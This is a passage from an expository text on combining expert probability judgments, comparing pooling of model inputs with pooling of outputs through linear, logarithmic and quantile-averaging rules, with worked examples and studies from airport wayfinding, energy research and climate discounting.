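In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) give the main philosophical defence of pooling inputs separately. They distinguish basic events, such as rain and heat, from events built out of them, such as "rain and heat". In their premise-based approach, the group pools its members' probabilities for each basic event, or premise, then uses the results to calculate the probabilities of all other events.

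The approach doesn't have to treat the premises as independent. The group could estimate the correlation between rain and heat by pooling its members' estimates of it. In the hurdle example, both experts believe the correlation is zero, so the pooled correlation is also zero and the forecast is still 0.25.

Dietrich and List offer three reasons for pooling the premises on their own. First, people tend to reason from premises to conclusions, so once the analyst knows an expert's probability for a premise, the expert's beliefs about other events add nothing relevant. Second, a group that pools its premises first reasons as a single rational agent would, and can explain its conclusion by citing those premises. Third, one can define a premise as an event whose pooled probability should depend only on what the experts think of that event. Dietrich and List acknowledge that this definition gives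 no guidance about which events qualify.

They also worry about spurious consensus, in which people agree on a conclusion but not on the grounds for it. For example, the expert who gave the two hurdles 0.8 and 0.2 and the expert who gave them 0.2 and 0.8 both forecast 0.16, but each thinks the other is badly wrong about both hurdles. Late pooling reports 0.16, which hides the conflict. Pooling the premises gives 0.25, the average over four possibilities: expert 1 is right about both hurdles (0.16), expert 2 is right about both (0.16), the optimist is right about each (0.64), or the pessimist is right about each (0.04). A reader who takes the last two possibilities seriously will prefer 0.25, even though it is higher than either expert's forecast.

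Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based approach must use a linear pool for the premises if they have certain logical connections and the group preserves unanimous judgments. Each premise's pooled probability is then a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. The approach drops the requirement that every other event's pooled probability depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. McConway showed that this requirement is equivalent to commuting with marginalization, so without it, pooling before and pooling after can give different answers.

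Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, add that people find composite events hard to judge. To give a probability for "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", an expert has to consider how the two might affect each other and what causes they might share. This is a good argument against asking experts for the output directly, but a weaker one against late pooling, where experts still judge only the inputs and the model computes the output from them.

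A more serious difficulty is deciding which events count as basic. Dietrich and List concede that no purely formal criterion settles this, but suggest that a basic event might be one that a natural language describes without words such as "and" and "or". A model's inputs are obvious candidates, but the modeller chooses them, and that choice can change the forecast. Dividing the hurdles into smaller steps lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20. In their 2014 chapter, Dietrich and List say one argument for the opposite approach is that it prevents this kind of influence. If the pooled probability of snow depends only on the experts' probabilities for snow, nobody can change it by adding hail to the list of questions.

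### An airport network pooled both ways

A Bayesian network represents variables as nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes it influences. Each node has a table of probabilities for its states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. These tables are the inputs, and they describe dependence explicitly, but averaging the experts' tables entry by entry doesn't give the same answer as pooling their forecasts afterwards.

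Pennock and Wellman give an example of a network with two events and an arrow from the first to the second. One expert gives the first event a probability of 0.2, and the second event 0.4 if the first occurs and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other expert's figures are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Their overall probabilities for the second event are 0.56 and 0.70, which average to 0.63. Averaging their inputs first instead gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.45, and a network with those inputs gives the second event a probability of 0.525.

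Pennock and Wellman then reverse the arrow and rewrite the tables to match, leaving each expert's joint distribution unchanged. Averaging the tables now gives a probability of 0.333 that both events occur, up from 0.30 with the original arrow. Pooling the joint distributions gives 0.36 in either direction. They prove that no table-by-table rule, averaging or otherwise, can give the same answer whichever way the arrows point while also respecting unanimity and not always following one expert.

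Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018), in *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, compared the two orders on a real network of 49 nodes and 58 arrows that describes how well passengers find their way around an airport. The "experts" were 99 online survey respondents, weighted equally. For early pooling, Farr and colleagues averaged the respondents' answers for each table entry and ran one network. For late pooling, they built and ran a network for each respondent, then averaged the results at six nodes.

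| Node and state | Early pooling | Late pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Wayfinding effective | 0.806 | 0.752 |
| Human factors good | 0.803 | 0.708 |
| Environmental factors good | 0.770 | 0.767 |
| Communication effective | 0.812 | 0.742 |
| Visual communication good | 0.709 | 0.819 |
| Navigation pathway simple | 0.689 | 0.651 |

"Human factors" includes passengers' spatial skills and anxiety. Early pooling gave the higher probability at five of the six nodes. Late pooling gave the higher probability for visual communication, where the gap was largest, at 0.11. Joint pooling would have given the same figures as late pooling, so the gaps come from averaging the tables separately.

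The subgroup results seem to conflict even more, but the order of pooling is not the only reason. For good human factors, early pooling gave a higher figure for men (0.837) than for women (0.779), whereas late pooling gave a higher figure for women (0.740) than for men (0.681). In the early version, Farr and colleagues set the network's gender node to female or male, so the result shows what all 99 respondents together implied about female and male travellers. In the late version, they grouped the respondents themselves by gender, averaging the networks of the 46 women separately from those of the 53 men.

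Farr and colleagues claim that the main advantage of early pooling is convenience. With a single network, an analyst can quickly test scenarios, check sensitivity to an input, or reason backwards from an outcome to its causes. With late pooling, the analyst has to change all 99 networks and pool again, although the researchers note that parallel computing lightens the work. Reasoning backwards also requires new weights. To match the joint pool after learning that wayfinding was effective, the analyst would have to weight each network by the probability it had given to that outcome, following Raiffa's rule.

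Late pooling shows how far the respondents disagree. Their individual results for good human factors ranged from about 0.2 to 1.0, and a single pooled network would have hidden that range. Farr and colleagues also object that an averaged table entry no longer reflects what any expert said, and that the pooled network has no coherent probability model behind it.

They also claim that late pooling keeps the network's conditional independence structure and early pooling loses it. Late pooling keeps it only within each respondent's own network. The linear pool of the 99 joint distributions generally loses it, and Pennock and Wellman observe that a network representing such a pool would usually need an arrow between every pair of nodes. Early pooling keeps the structure, because a single network with averaged tables has the same arrows as the originals.

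Farr and colleagues assumed that the respondents agreed on the causal arrows. When experts also disagree about causes, pooling their probabilities may not be enough. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) report broadly negative results from combining causal judgments by pooling probabilities, and turn to combining the causal judgments separately.

Farr and colleagues did not compare either set of figures with how often passengers actually found their way, so we can't tell from the study which order was more accurate. The researchers gave respondents equal weight because wayfinding is a personal experience, so the respondents may not have been disagreeing about a single fact. If each person described their own trips, the networks differ because passengers differ, and late pooling computes the average over passengers. If they were all estimating the same typical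 passenger, the networks differ because the respondents disagreed, and only data on real passengers could show which set of figures is closer.

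## What happens with logarithmic pools and averaged quantiles?

By McConway's theorem, every rule except the linear pool gives different forecasts for some models depending on whether analysts pool before or after the model runs, even if they keep each expert's inputs together. Analysts still use logarithmic pools and averaged quantiles, partly because both give narrower forecasts than the linear pool does. The logarithmic pool also commutes with some operations that the linear pool does not.

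### Evidence, units and independence

Suppose new evidence arrives after the experts have given their distributions, and they all agree on how probable that evidence would be for each value x of the unknown quantity. This probability, L(x), is the likelihood. By Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their density by L(x) and rescales. Pooling the updated densities then gives, apart from the rescaling constant,

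(L f₁)^w₁ × … × (L fₙ)^wₙ = L^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × f₁^w₁ × … × fₙ^wₙ = L × f₁^w₁ × … × fₙ^wₙ

because the weights add up to one. The last expression is also the result of pooling first and then updating the pool. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. According to de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Combining probability distributions*, Genest and co-authors proved in 1984 that only the logarithmic pool has it.

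In one example, four experts estimate the probability that a unit survives a test. The means of their distributions are 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. Nine out of ten units then survive in an experiment. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool has a mean of 0.899 after the experiment, whether the analyst pools before or after updating. The linear pool has a mean of 0.893 if the analyst pools first, and 0.890 if each expert updates first and the weights stay equal.

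External Bayesianity has a drawback, which the two-hurdle plan illustrates. One expert gave each hurdle a 0.8 probability of being cleared, and the other gave each 0.2. Clearing the first hurdle raised the linear pool's probability for the second from 0.5 to 0.68. The logarithmic pool's probability stays at 0.5 because its weights don't change with the experts' successes and failures unless the analyst changes them.

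The logarithmic pool also commutes with one-to-one changes of variable, for nearly the same reason. Converting growth rates to doubling times multiplies every expert's density at a given point by the same stretching factor, which comes out of the pool unchanged, as L did. So if a model has a single input and gives a different output for each value of it, pooling before or after the model runs gives the same forecast, however curved the model is. Compound growth is one such model.

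The logarithmic pool keeps inputs independent if every expert regards them as independent. If expert i's joint density is gᵢ(x) × hᵢ(y), the pooled density is also a function of x times a function of y, so pooling each input separately gives the same result as pooling the joint densities. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) distinguishes this property, called factorization preservation, from preserving independence between any two events. The logarithmic pool lacks the second property because an event can include several combinations of input values whose relative probabilities the experts dispute.

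### The two hurdles in odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds.

The experts' odds for each hurdle are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the analyst pools the inputs, the pooled odds are the geometric mean, √(4 × 0.25) = 1, which is a probability of 0.5. The chance of clearing both hurdles is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

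To pool the outputs, the analyst combines the experts' forecasts for the whole plan, which are 0.64 and 0.04. The odds are 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 and 0.04/0.96 = 0.042, and their geometric mean is 0.272. The pooled probability is 0.272/1.272, or about 0.21.

The results differ because "failure" combines three outcomes: clearing only the first hurdle, clearing only the second, and clearing neither. Before rescaling, success has a weight of √(0.64 × 0.04) = 0.16 in both calculations. Pooling the inputs also gives each of the three failures a weight of 0.16, for a total of 0.48. Pooling the outputs instead gives failure a weight of 0.59, the geometric mean of the experts' total failure probabilities, 0.36 and 0.96.

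When outcomes are merged, the geometric mean of the experts' total probabilities is at least the sum of the geometric means for the separate outcomes. The two are equal only if the experts agree on the relative probabilities of the merged outcomes. Late logarithmic pooling therefore favours outputs that can come about in several ways when the experts disagree about which way is likely. If clearing either hurdle were enough, success would be the merged outcome, and its probability would be 0.79 with late pooling and 0.75 with early pooling.

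For the original plan, pooling the inputs gave 0.25. Late linear pooling raises this to 0.34, while late logarithmic pooling lowers it to 0.21. With five hurdles, late linear pooling gives 0.164, more than thirteen times the 0.012 from late logarithmic pooling, so the result still depends heavily on the pooling rule after an analyst decides to pool forecasts.

(Pooling the inputs gives 0.25 under both rules only because 0.8 and 0.2 are equally far from one half. If the experts had given a hurdle 0.9 and 0.2, the linear pool would be 0.55 and the logarithmic pool 0.60.)

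### Vetoes and narrow pools

If one expert gives a value zero probability, a logarithmic pool does too. Later evidence can't change this, because updating multiplies zero by the likelihood. The linear pool, by contrast, includes every value that any expert considers plausible, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out.

Near-zero probabilities have almost the same effect. Suppose one expert gives a hurdle a probability of one half and another gives it one in a million. The linear pool is about 0.25 and the logarithmic pool about 0.001. If the second expert says one in a trillion instead, the linear pool hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool falls to about one in a million. Few people can judge the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion, so that difference is a weak basis for changing the forecast a thousandfold.

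A veto is useful when an expert knows of a physical limit that the others have overlooked, but harmful when the zero comes from the analyst's choice of curve, such as a uniform distribution that ends at the highest value the expert happened to mention.

The order of pooling affects how often vetoes occur. In the earlier example of two costs, one expert was sure they were 10 and 20, and the other that they were 20 and 10. Each rules out the other's inputs, so a logarithmic pool of the inputs doesn't exist. But both are certain that the total is 30, so a logarithmic pool of the outputs gives 30 with certainty. Pooling early discards every set of inputs that any expert considers impossible, while pooling late discards an output only if some expert thinks no inputs could produce it.

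The logarithmic pool is also usually narrower than the linear pool, because a value needs support from all the experts to keep much probability. For normal distributions, the pooled variance depends only on the experts' own variances:

1/σ² = w₁/σ₁² + … + wₙ/σₙ²

This formula doesn't include the distance between the experts' means. In the linear pool, the variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between the means always adds width. In the earlier test case, moving the second expert's mean from 120 to 200 would raise the linear pool's standard deviation from 12.7 to 50.6, but the logarithmic pool's would stay at 6.3.

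The difference is smaller when experts roughly agree. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software for clinical trials that offers both pools. In its example, one clinician expects 30% of patients to respond to a drug, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and another expects 42%, with a standard deviation of 10. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 10.9 points. A logarithmic pool of the same beta distributions would have a standard deviation of about 8.9.

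### Consulting experts one at a time

When a person hears from experts one at a time, the order may also matter. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a reader who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election and then reads a columnist who gives 80%. The reader combines the two numbers and updates all related beliefs by Jeffrey conditionalization. This rule keeps the reader's probabilities for other matters given a win, and given a loss, and recalculates the rest. The reader then does the same with a second columnist, who writes about another race.

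One would expect the reader to end up with the same beliefs whichever column they opened first. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, under four conditions, only multiplicative pooling guarantees this. The rule must treat both parties alike, have no sudden jumps, return one half when both probabilities are one half, and give a higher result when one party's probability rises while the other's stays at one half. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the odds without taking a root. The reader's odds of 2/3 and the columnist's odds of 4 become 8/3, a probability of 73%.

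In the worked example, the second columnist gives the other candidate 60%, and the reader reaches a probability of 18/29, or about 0.62, that both candidates win, whichever columnist they read first. If the reader averaged the probabilities instead, the answer would be 0.456 with the first columnist read first and 0.479 with the second read first. Geometric pooling, the equal-weight logarithmic rule, also fails the test.

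This is a different requirement from getting the same forecast whether we pool before or after the model, and a rule that meets it can do worse at making those forecasts match. For the two hurdles, multiplicative pooling gives 0.25 if applied to the inputs and 0.07 if applied to the outputs. It also lacks external Bayesianity. If both experts have already taken the same poll into account, multiplying their odds counts the poll twice. Two forecasts of 80% would combine to give 94%, which may be right if the experts' evidence is separate but not if it is shared. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim their rule is always best, and say it may be inappropriate when one party is better informed.

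### Averaging quantiles

To sample from a quantile average, a computer draws a random percentile, finds each expert's value at that percentile, and averages the values. Cooke notes that the quantile average is the distribution of the experts' average when their values are perfectly rank-correlated, meaning that they all fall at the same percentile of their respective distributions.

If the model is a rising straight line, y = a + bx, each expert's percentile for y is a plus b times their percentile for x. Averaging the percentiles before or after this calculation gives the same result. (A falling line swaps the 5th percentile with the 95th, but the order still doesn't matter.)

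With a curved model, it matters whether the experts' inputs are pooled before the model runs or their forecasts afterwards. Suppose the two experts on growth now give ranges, and the output is again the ten-year multiple. When a model's output rises with its input, each percentile of the output is the model's result at the same percentile of the input.

| Percentile | Cautious expert | Optimistic expert | Multiple, averaged before | Multiple, averaged after |
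|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 5% | 20% | 3.25 | 3.91 |
| 50th | 10% | 30% | 6.19 | 8.19 |
| 95th | 15% | 40% | 11.35 | 16.49 |

With the linear pool, keeping the experts' full distributions removed the gap between early and late pooling. But quantile averaging produces a Jensen gap at every percentile, because it averages values, as an analyst does when averaging the experts' best guesses.

Taking the median of the experts' percentiles, instead of the mean, avoids the problem for a single input if the number of experts is odd, because the middle value at each percentile stays in the middle after any increasing transformation. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, cite a related result by Hora and colleagues that the median of the experts' probabilities gives the same distribution as the median of their quantiles.

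When a model has several inputs, averaging quantiles before it runs can give a different result from averaging them afterwards, even if the model only adds the inputs. A quantile describes a single quantity, so the analyst has to average each input separately and then assume how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose one expert is certain of the first of two costs and gives the second a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, while the other expert does the reverse. Each expert's total has a standard deviation of 10, and so does the quantile average of the totals. Averaging the quantiles of each cost first gives each cost a standard deviation of 5, so the total has a standard deviation of 7.1 if the costs are independent.

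### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the quantile average has the same mean as the equal-weight linear pool, which averages probabilities, but always has a lower variance. In Cooke's version of the result, the average of the experts' own variances lies between the two. In the test case, the variance is 162.5 for the linear pool and 56.25 for the quantile average, while the experts' own variances average 62.5.

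Lichtendahl and colleagues then tested both rules on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average performed better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that Busetti (2017) found quantile averaging more accurate than both linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts had large biases. This may be because averaging quantiles lets errors in opposite directions cancel, while a linear pool leaves a separate peak near each wrong answer.

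Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite two studies of electricity prices that favoured averaging probabilities, a third that favoured averaging quantiles, and a study of wave heights that found little difference. For panels of experts, Cooke found that averaging quantiles often produced distributions that were far too narrow. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise, in which the analyst draws the experts' cumulative distributions as curves and averages them along slanted lines. Averaging along vertical lines would be the same as averaging probabilities, and averaging along horizontal lines would be the same as averaging quantiles. The analyst uses past data to set the angle between the two. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng let the angle vary along the curve, because they found that one method can be better in the tails and the other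 in the middle.

### Which rules commute with which operations

The table below assumes fixed weights unless it says otherwise. "No" means that the two orders give different answers for at least some judgments.

| Operation | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line change of one quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Curved one-to-one change of one quantity | Yes | Yes | No |
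| Running a model that merges different inputs into one output | Yes, if each expert's inputs stay together | No | No |
| Updating on evidence that all experts interpret alike | Only if the weights change too | Yes | No |
| Building a joint distribution from independent inputs | No | Yes | No standard joint version |

If the analyst reweights the experts by Raiffa's rule whenever evidence arrives, the linear pool commutes with every operation in the table except the last. The logarithmic pool is more convenient when inputs are independent and data keep arriving, but an analyst who uses it has to choose whether to pool before or after the model runs, and justify that choice.

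### Why a linear pool can be too wide

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, and if true values fall below their 5th percentile 5% of the time, below their median half the time, and so on. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasters' probabilities for a yes-or-no event gives an uncalibrated forecast. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), they extended the result to forecasts of quantities.

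In one of their models, an event depends on the sum of two independent factors and some noise, and each of two calibrated experts observes a different factor. If the factors and the noise all have the same variance and both experts say 80%, someone who knew both factors would say 99%. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 80%.

For quantities, the proof uses the probability that each expert gave to values below the one that occurred. For a calibrated expert, this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, so its variance is 1/12. The linear pool's probability is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so if the experts are all calibrated, its variance is below 1/12 unless their probabilities are perfectly correlated. A lower variance means that the true value falls near the middle of the pooled distribution too often and in its tails too rarely, so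 the distribution is too wide.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested two corrections. The spread-adjusted pool shrinks or stretches each expert's distribution around its median by a factor c before averaging. The beta-transformed pool averages the cumulative probabilities and passes the result through an adjustable curve:

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₙFₙ(y))

Here Fᵢ(y) is expert i's probability that the quantity is at most y, and B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution whose two parameters the analyst estimates from past forecasts.

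In a simulation, three calibrated forecasters shared one piece of information, and each also had one of their own. Their forecasts had typical standard deviations between 1.73 and 1.79. The linear pool's was 1.94, although a forecast using all the information would have been narrower than any of the three. The spread-adjusted pool, with c estimated at 0.78, reduced the standard deviation to 1.62, and the beta-transformed pool reduced it to 1.57. Both corrected pools scored better than the linear pool on 500 new cases, but the linear pool still scored better than each individual forecaster.

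Forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport gave a similar result. Over 559 days, the linear pool of eight forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 2.15°C. The corrected pools had typical standard deviations of 1.79°C and 1.77°C, and again scored better. For daily stock returns, the corrections made almost no difference.

Neither correction is linear, so an analyst who uses one must again decide whether to apply it before or after running the model. Both need a record of past forecasts and outcomes. A weather service has hundreds of days of these to learn from, while a panel that meets once to discuss a new drug may have no record at all. If there are past outcomes for the model's output but not for its inputs, the analyst can calibrate the correction only on the output.

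Whether an expert panel needs correction depends on how confident its members are. The theorem about excess width assumes that each expert is calibrated. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, the extra spread from linear pooling makes up for some of the missing uncertainty. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pooling succeeds in practice, and they suggest that the plain linear pool, with c = 1, can be useful for overconfident experts. Yu and colleagues likewise match averaged probabilities to forecasts that are too narrow, and averaged quantiles to forecasts that are too wide.

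## Does pooling early cancel the experts' errors?

The main statistical argument for input-by-input pooling is that averaging can remove some of the experts' mistakes before the model magnifies them. Whether this works depends on why the experts disagree.

*Gamma Discounting and the Combination of Forecasts* (Freeman and Groom, 2010) describes two ways to interpret disagreement among experts. An analyst can assume each expert is either right or wrong, which makes their answers rival accounts. Or the analyst can assume every expert is wrong to some degree, which makes their answers noisy measurements of a single true value.

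If the two experts on the two-hurdle plan offer competing accounts, the plan's chance of success is either 0.64 or 0.04. Each expert's answers should then be used together, and the forecast is the average of the two results, 0.34.

If the experts' answers are noisy measurements, expert 1's 0.8 for each hurdle is probably too high, expert 2's 0.2 is probably too low, and the best estimate for each hurdle is about 0.5. Multiplying those estimates gives 0.25. Multiplying each expert's answers first gives 0.64 and 0.04. The first is 0.39 too high and the second is only 0.21 too low, so their average of 0.34 is 0.09 too high.

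### Baker and Olaleye's model

Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, developed the noisy-measurement argument for events that an analyst has split into independent parts. Olaleye (2013), in *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities*, a master's thesis that Baker supervised, sets out the model:

qᵢⱼ = pᵢ + εᵢⱼ + μᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here qᵢⱼ is expert j's probability for hurdle i, and pᵢ is the true probability. The other three terms are errors that average zero:

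- ε is an error that experts share about the same hurdle, perhaps because they all rely on one laboratory's report.
- μ is an error that runs through one expert's answers, such as general optimism.
- δ is an idiosyncratic error, unrelated to any other.

Let σ² be the variance of μ, and let ρ be the correlation between one expert's values of μ for two different hurdles. The covariance of those two values is then ρσ².

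With two hurdles and n experts, late pooling averages the n products q₁ⱼq₂ⱼ. Each includes the product of one expert's two errors, which has an expected value of ρσ². The expected forecast is therefore p₁p₂ + ρσ², however many experts there are.

Early pooling multiplies the panel's average for hurdle 1 by its average for hurdle 2. This equals the average of all n² products of one expert's answer for hurdle 1 and any expert's answer for hurdle 2. Only n of these products use the same expert's answers for both hurdles. In the rest, the two errors come from different experts, so their product averages zero. The expected forecast is therefore p₁p₂ + ρσ²/n, and with five experts early pooling removes four fifths of the error ρσ².

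Much of the remaining error is the same in both orders. Let e₁ⱼ and e₂ⱼ be expert j's total errors for the two hurdles, and ē₁ and ē₂ the panel's averages. The forecast errors are

early: p₁ē₂ + p₂ē₁ + ē₁ē₂

late: p₁ē₂ + p₂ē₁ + the average of e₁ⱼe₂ⱼ

Only the last terms differ. When the experts' errors are small, their products are even smaller, so pooling before or after the model runs makes little difference to accuracy.

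### A million simulated panels

Olaleye simulated panels of five experts judging two hurdles, with a million runs for each combination of settings. The true probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives results for runs in which μ was the only error. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the mean error but not in the mean absolute error.

| σ | ρ | Mean error, early | Mean error, late | Mean absolute error, early | Mean absolute error, late | Runs in which late was closer |
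|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.057 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.074 | 42% |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.006 | −0.032 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.251 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.289 | 27% |

The mean errors match the formulas. For example, ρσ² is 0.032 when σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8. But the mean absolute errors for those settings are close, at 0.068 and 0.074, and late pooling was nearer the truth in 42% of runs.

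Olaleye attributes late pooling's successes to randomness. The error formulas show that when late pooling gives the higher forecast, it is closer to the truth whenever the early forecast is too low by more than half the gap between the two forecasts.

The largest advantages for early pooling come from implausible settings. With σ = 0.5, many simulated experts give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Olaleye reports similar results from a version that cut answers off at those limits and another that added the errors to the logarithm of the odds. In the log-odds version with ρ = 0.8, the mean absolute errors were 0.169 for early pooling and 0.200 for late. But σ was at least 5 in that version, so an error of one standard deviation multiplied or divided the odds by about 150 or more.

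### An energy research portfolio

Olaleye then applied both orders of pooling to real judgments about solar power, carbon capture and nuclear power. The judgments came from earlier studies by Baker and colleagues, in which experts estimated the probability that each technology would overcome its technical hurdles at a given level of research funding.

Three experts judged inorganic solar cells under low funding. Expert 1 gave the three hurdles 0.8, 1 and 0.8, expert 2 gave them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and expert 3 gave each 0.1. Their forecasts were 0.64, 0.162 and 0.001, which average to 0.27. Averaging the experts' values for each hurdle first gave a forecast of 0.15.

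| Technology | Research funding | Early pooling | Late pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical looping (carbon capture) | High | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Inorganic solar | Medium | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Post-combustion (carbon capture) | Medium | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Third-generation solar | Low | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Early pooling gave the higher probability in ten of the 21 combinations Olaleye recalculated, late pooling in another ten, and one was a tie. Late pooling gave a much higher probability for chemical looping because some experts were consistently more optimistic than others. With medium funding, one expert gave the technology's five hurdles probabilities between 50% and 85%, while another gave each hurdle 2%.

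Any one of four methods would be enough for post-combustion capture, so early pooling gave the higher probability, as it did for the two hurdles when clearing either was enough. For third-generation solar, no expert was consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

Olaleye put the probabilities into a model that chose which research to fund to minimise the expected cost of climate damage and emissions cuts. Pooling early instead of late changed the best portfolio at 4 of 13 budget levels. Olaleye then costed the late-pooling portfolios using the early-pooling probabilities. At those four levels, their expected cost was $1.4 billion to $13.3 billion higher than that of the early-pooling portfolios, or 0.01% to 0.1% of a total of about $13 trillion.

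The largest loss, $13.3 billion, came with a research budget of $600 million. Late pooling moved $172 million out of post-combustion capture, mostly into inorganic solar and the other kinds of carbon capture. The loss was tiny beside the total but 22 times the research budget, which fits Baker and Olaleye's conclusion that the differences may be quite small on average but can be significant in individual decisions. However, the calculation assumes that the early-pooling probabilities are correct, so it can't show that early pooling led to better investments.

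### When the assumptions fail

Baker and Olaleye assume that the experts' errors average zero. If the whole panel is too pessimistic, averaging does not remove the pessimism, and late pooling's higher forecast may be closer to the truth. If the true probability of clearing each hurdle in the two-hurdle plan were 0.7, the plan would have a 0.49 chance of success, and late pooling's forecast of 0.34 would be better than early pooling's 0.25.

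Errors are also unlikely to average zero when a hurdle is nearly certain to be cleared, because an expert's estimate can be too low by more than it can be too high. A plan that must clear ten independent hurdles, each with a true 0.95 probability of being cleared, has a 0.60 chance of success. If the experts' estimates average 0.90 for each hurdle, early pooling gives 0.35.

A more basic assumption is that the experts are all measuring the same true value, which Baker and Olaleye define as the belief the whole expert community would hold if it could avoid every bias and error. Nobody can observe that belief, and Olaleye's thesis doesn't compare either set of probabilities with what later happened to the technologies.

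Olaleye compared each expert with the rest of the panel to see whether an expert's errors were consistent across answers. One solar expert was below the panel's average on only 2 of 21 hurdles, and another was above it on only 3. In carbon capture, one expert was never above the median. These patterns could come from optimism and pessimism or from knowledge that affects several hurdles, and comparing experts with one another doesn't show which.

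Suppose expert 1 in the two-hurdle plan has seen a new material that would help with both hurdles, and expert 2 thinks the material will fail. Each expert's probabilities for the two hurdles should then be high or low together, because both depend on whether the material works. Early pooling combines expert 1's probability for one hurdle with expert 2's for the other, even though the material can't both work and fail.

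If one of these experts is right, early pooling's forecast of 0.25 is either 0.39 too low or 0.21 too high, while late pooling's 0.34 is off by 0.30 either way. The average squared error is 0.098 for early pooling and 0.090 for late pooling, so pooling early loses little accuracy. The more serious problem is that a client who sees only the 0.25 doesn't learn that the plan is either likely to succeed or almost sure to fail, or that testing the material would show which.

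The model also assumes that the hurdles are independent. If one breakthrough would help the team clear both, the chance of clearing both is higher than p₁p₂, even when every expert knows p₁ and p₂ exactly. Pooling late doesn't solve this problem. If both experts give each hurdle 0.5, early and late pooling both give 0.25. The analyst has to ask the experts about the dependence, which *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* recommends whenever independence isn't a sensible simplification.

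### Treating experts' answers as data

Bayesian methods make these assumptions explicit. The analyst starts with a prior opinion, treats the experts' answers as evidence, and asks how probable those answers would be for each possible truth. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) includes terms for each expert's bias, calibration and accuracy, and for the dependence between experts.

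Assumptions of this kind can lead to familiar pooling rules. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) consider an analyst who specifies only the average answers to expect from the experts and imposes a consistency condition. They derive a linear pool that includes the analyst's own prior as one of its members. If the experts' answers are independent of each other once the outcome is known, Genest and Schervish derive a multiplicative formula instead.

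A Bayesian analyst also has to account for the error that averaging leaves behind. Suppose μ is the only error, and the analyst starts with no opinion about either hurdle and ignores the limits at 0 and 1. If the panel's average is still too high for hurdle 1, it is probably too high for hurdle 2 as well. Given the experts' answers, the analyst's uncertainty about p₁ and p₂ therefore has a covariance of ρσ²/n, and the chance of clearing both hurdles is

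(average for hurdle 1) × (average for hurdle 2) + ρσ²/n

The analyst can estimate ρσ² with the usual sample covariance of the experts' answers, which has n − 1 in the denominator. The forecast then lies 1/(n − 1) of the way from the early forecast to the late one. That is a quarter of the way with five experts. With two, the forecast equals the late one, so even the noisy-measurement reading gives 0.34 for the two-hurdle plan. Two answers as far apart as 0.8 and 0.2 leave too much uncertainty about their average to justify 0.25.

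This seems to contradict Baker and Olaleye, who found that early pooling overestimates by ρσ²/n on average. They hold the truth fixed and average over the experts' possible errors, while the Bayesian analyst holds the experts' answers fixed and averages over possible truths. A prior opinion about the hurdles would change the Bayesian figure. But the disputed term shrinks as the panel grows, so with many independent experts both approaches support pooling noisy measurements early.

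### Discounting the distant future

Economists face the same choice when they value costs and benefits that are centuries away. At a discount rate r, a pound due in H years is worth e^(−rH) pounds today, a number called the discount factor. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) used 2,160 economists' opinions on the discount rate for projects to limit climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

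Weitzman pooled late. He calculated a discount factor from each economist's rate, averaged the factors, and converted the average back to a single rate:

R(H) = −(1/H) × ln(average of e^(−rH))

The combined discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens, because economists with high rates give the distant future almost no value and so add almost nothing to the average. If one economist says 1% and another says 7%, the combined rate is 4.0% for one year, 2.8% for 30 years, 1.7% for 100 and 1.2% for 400.

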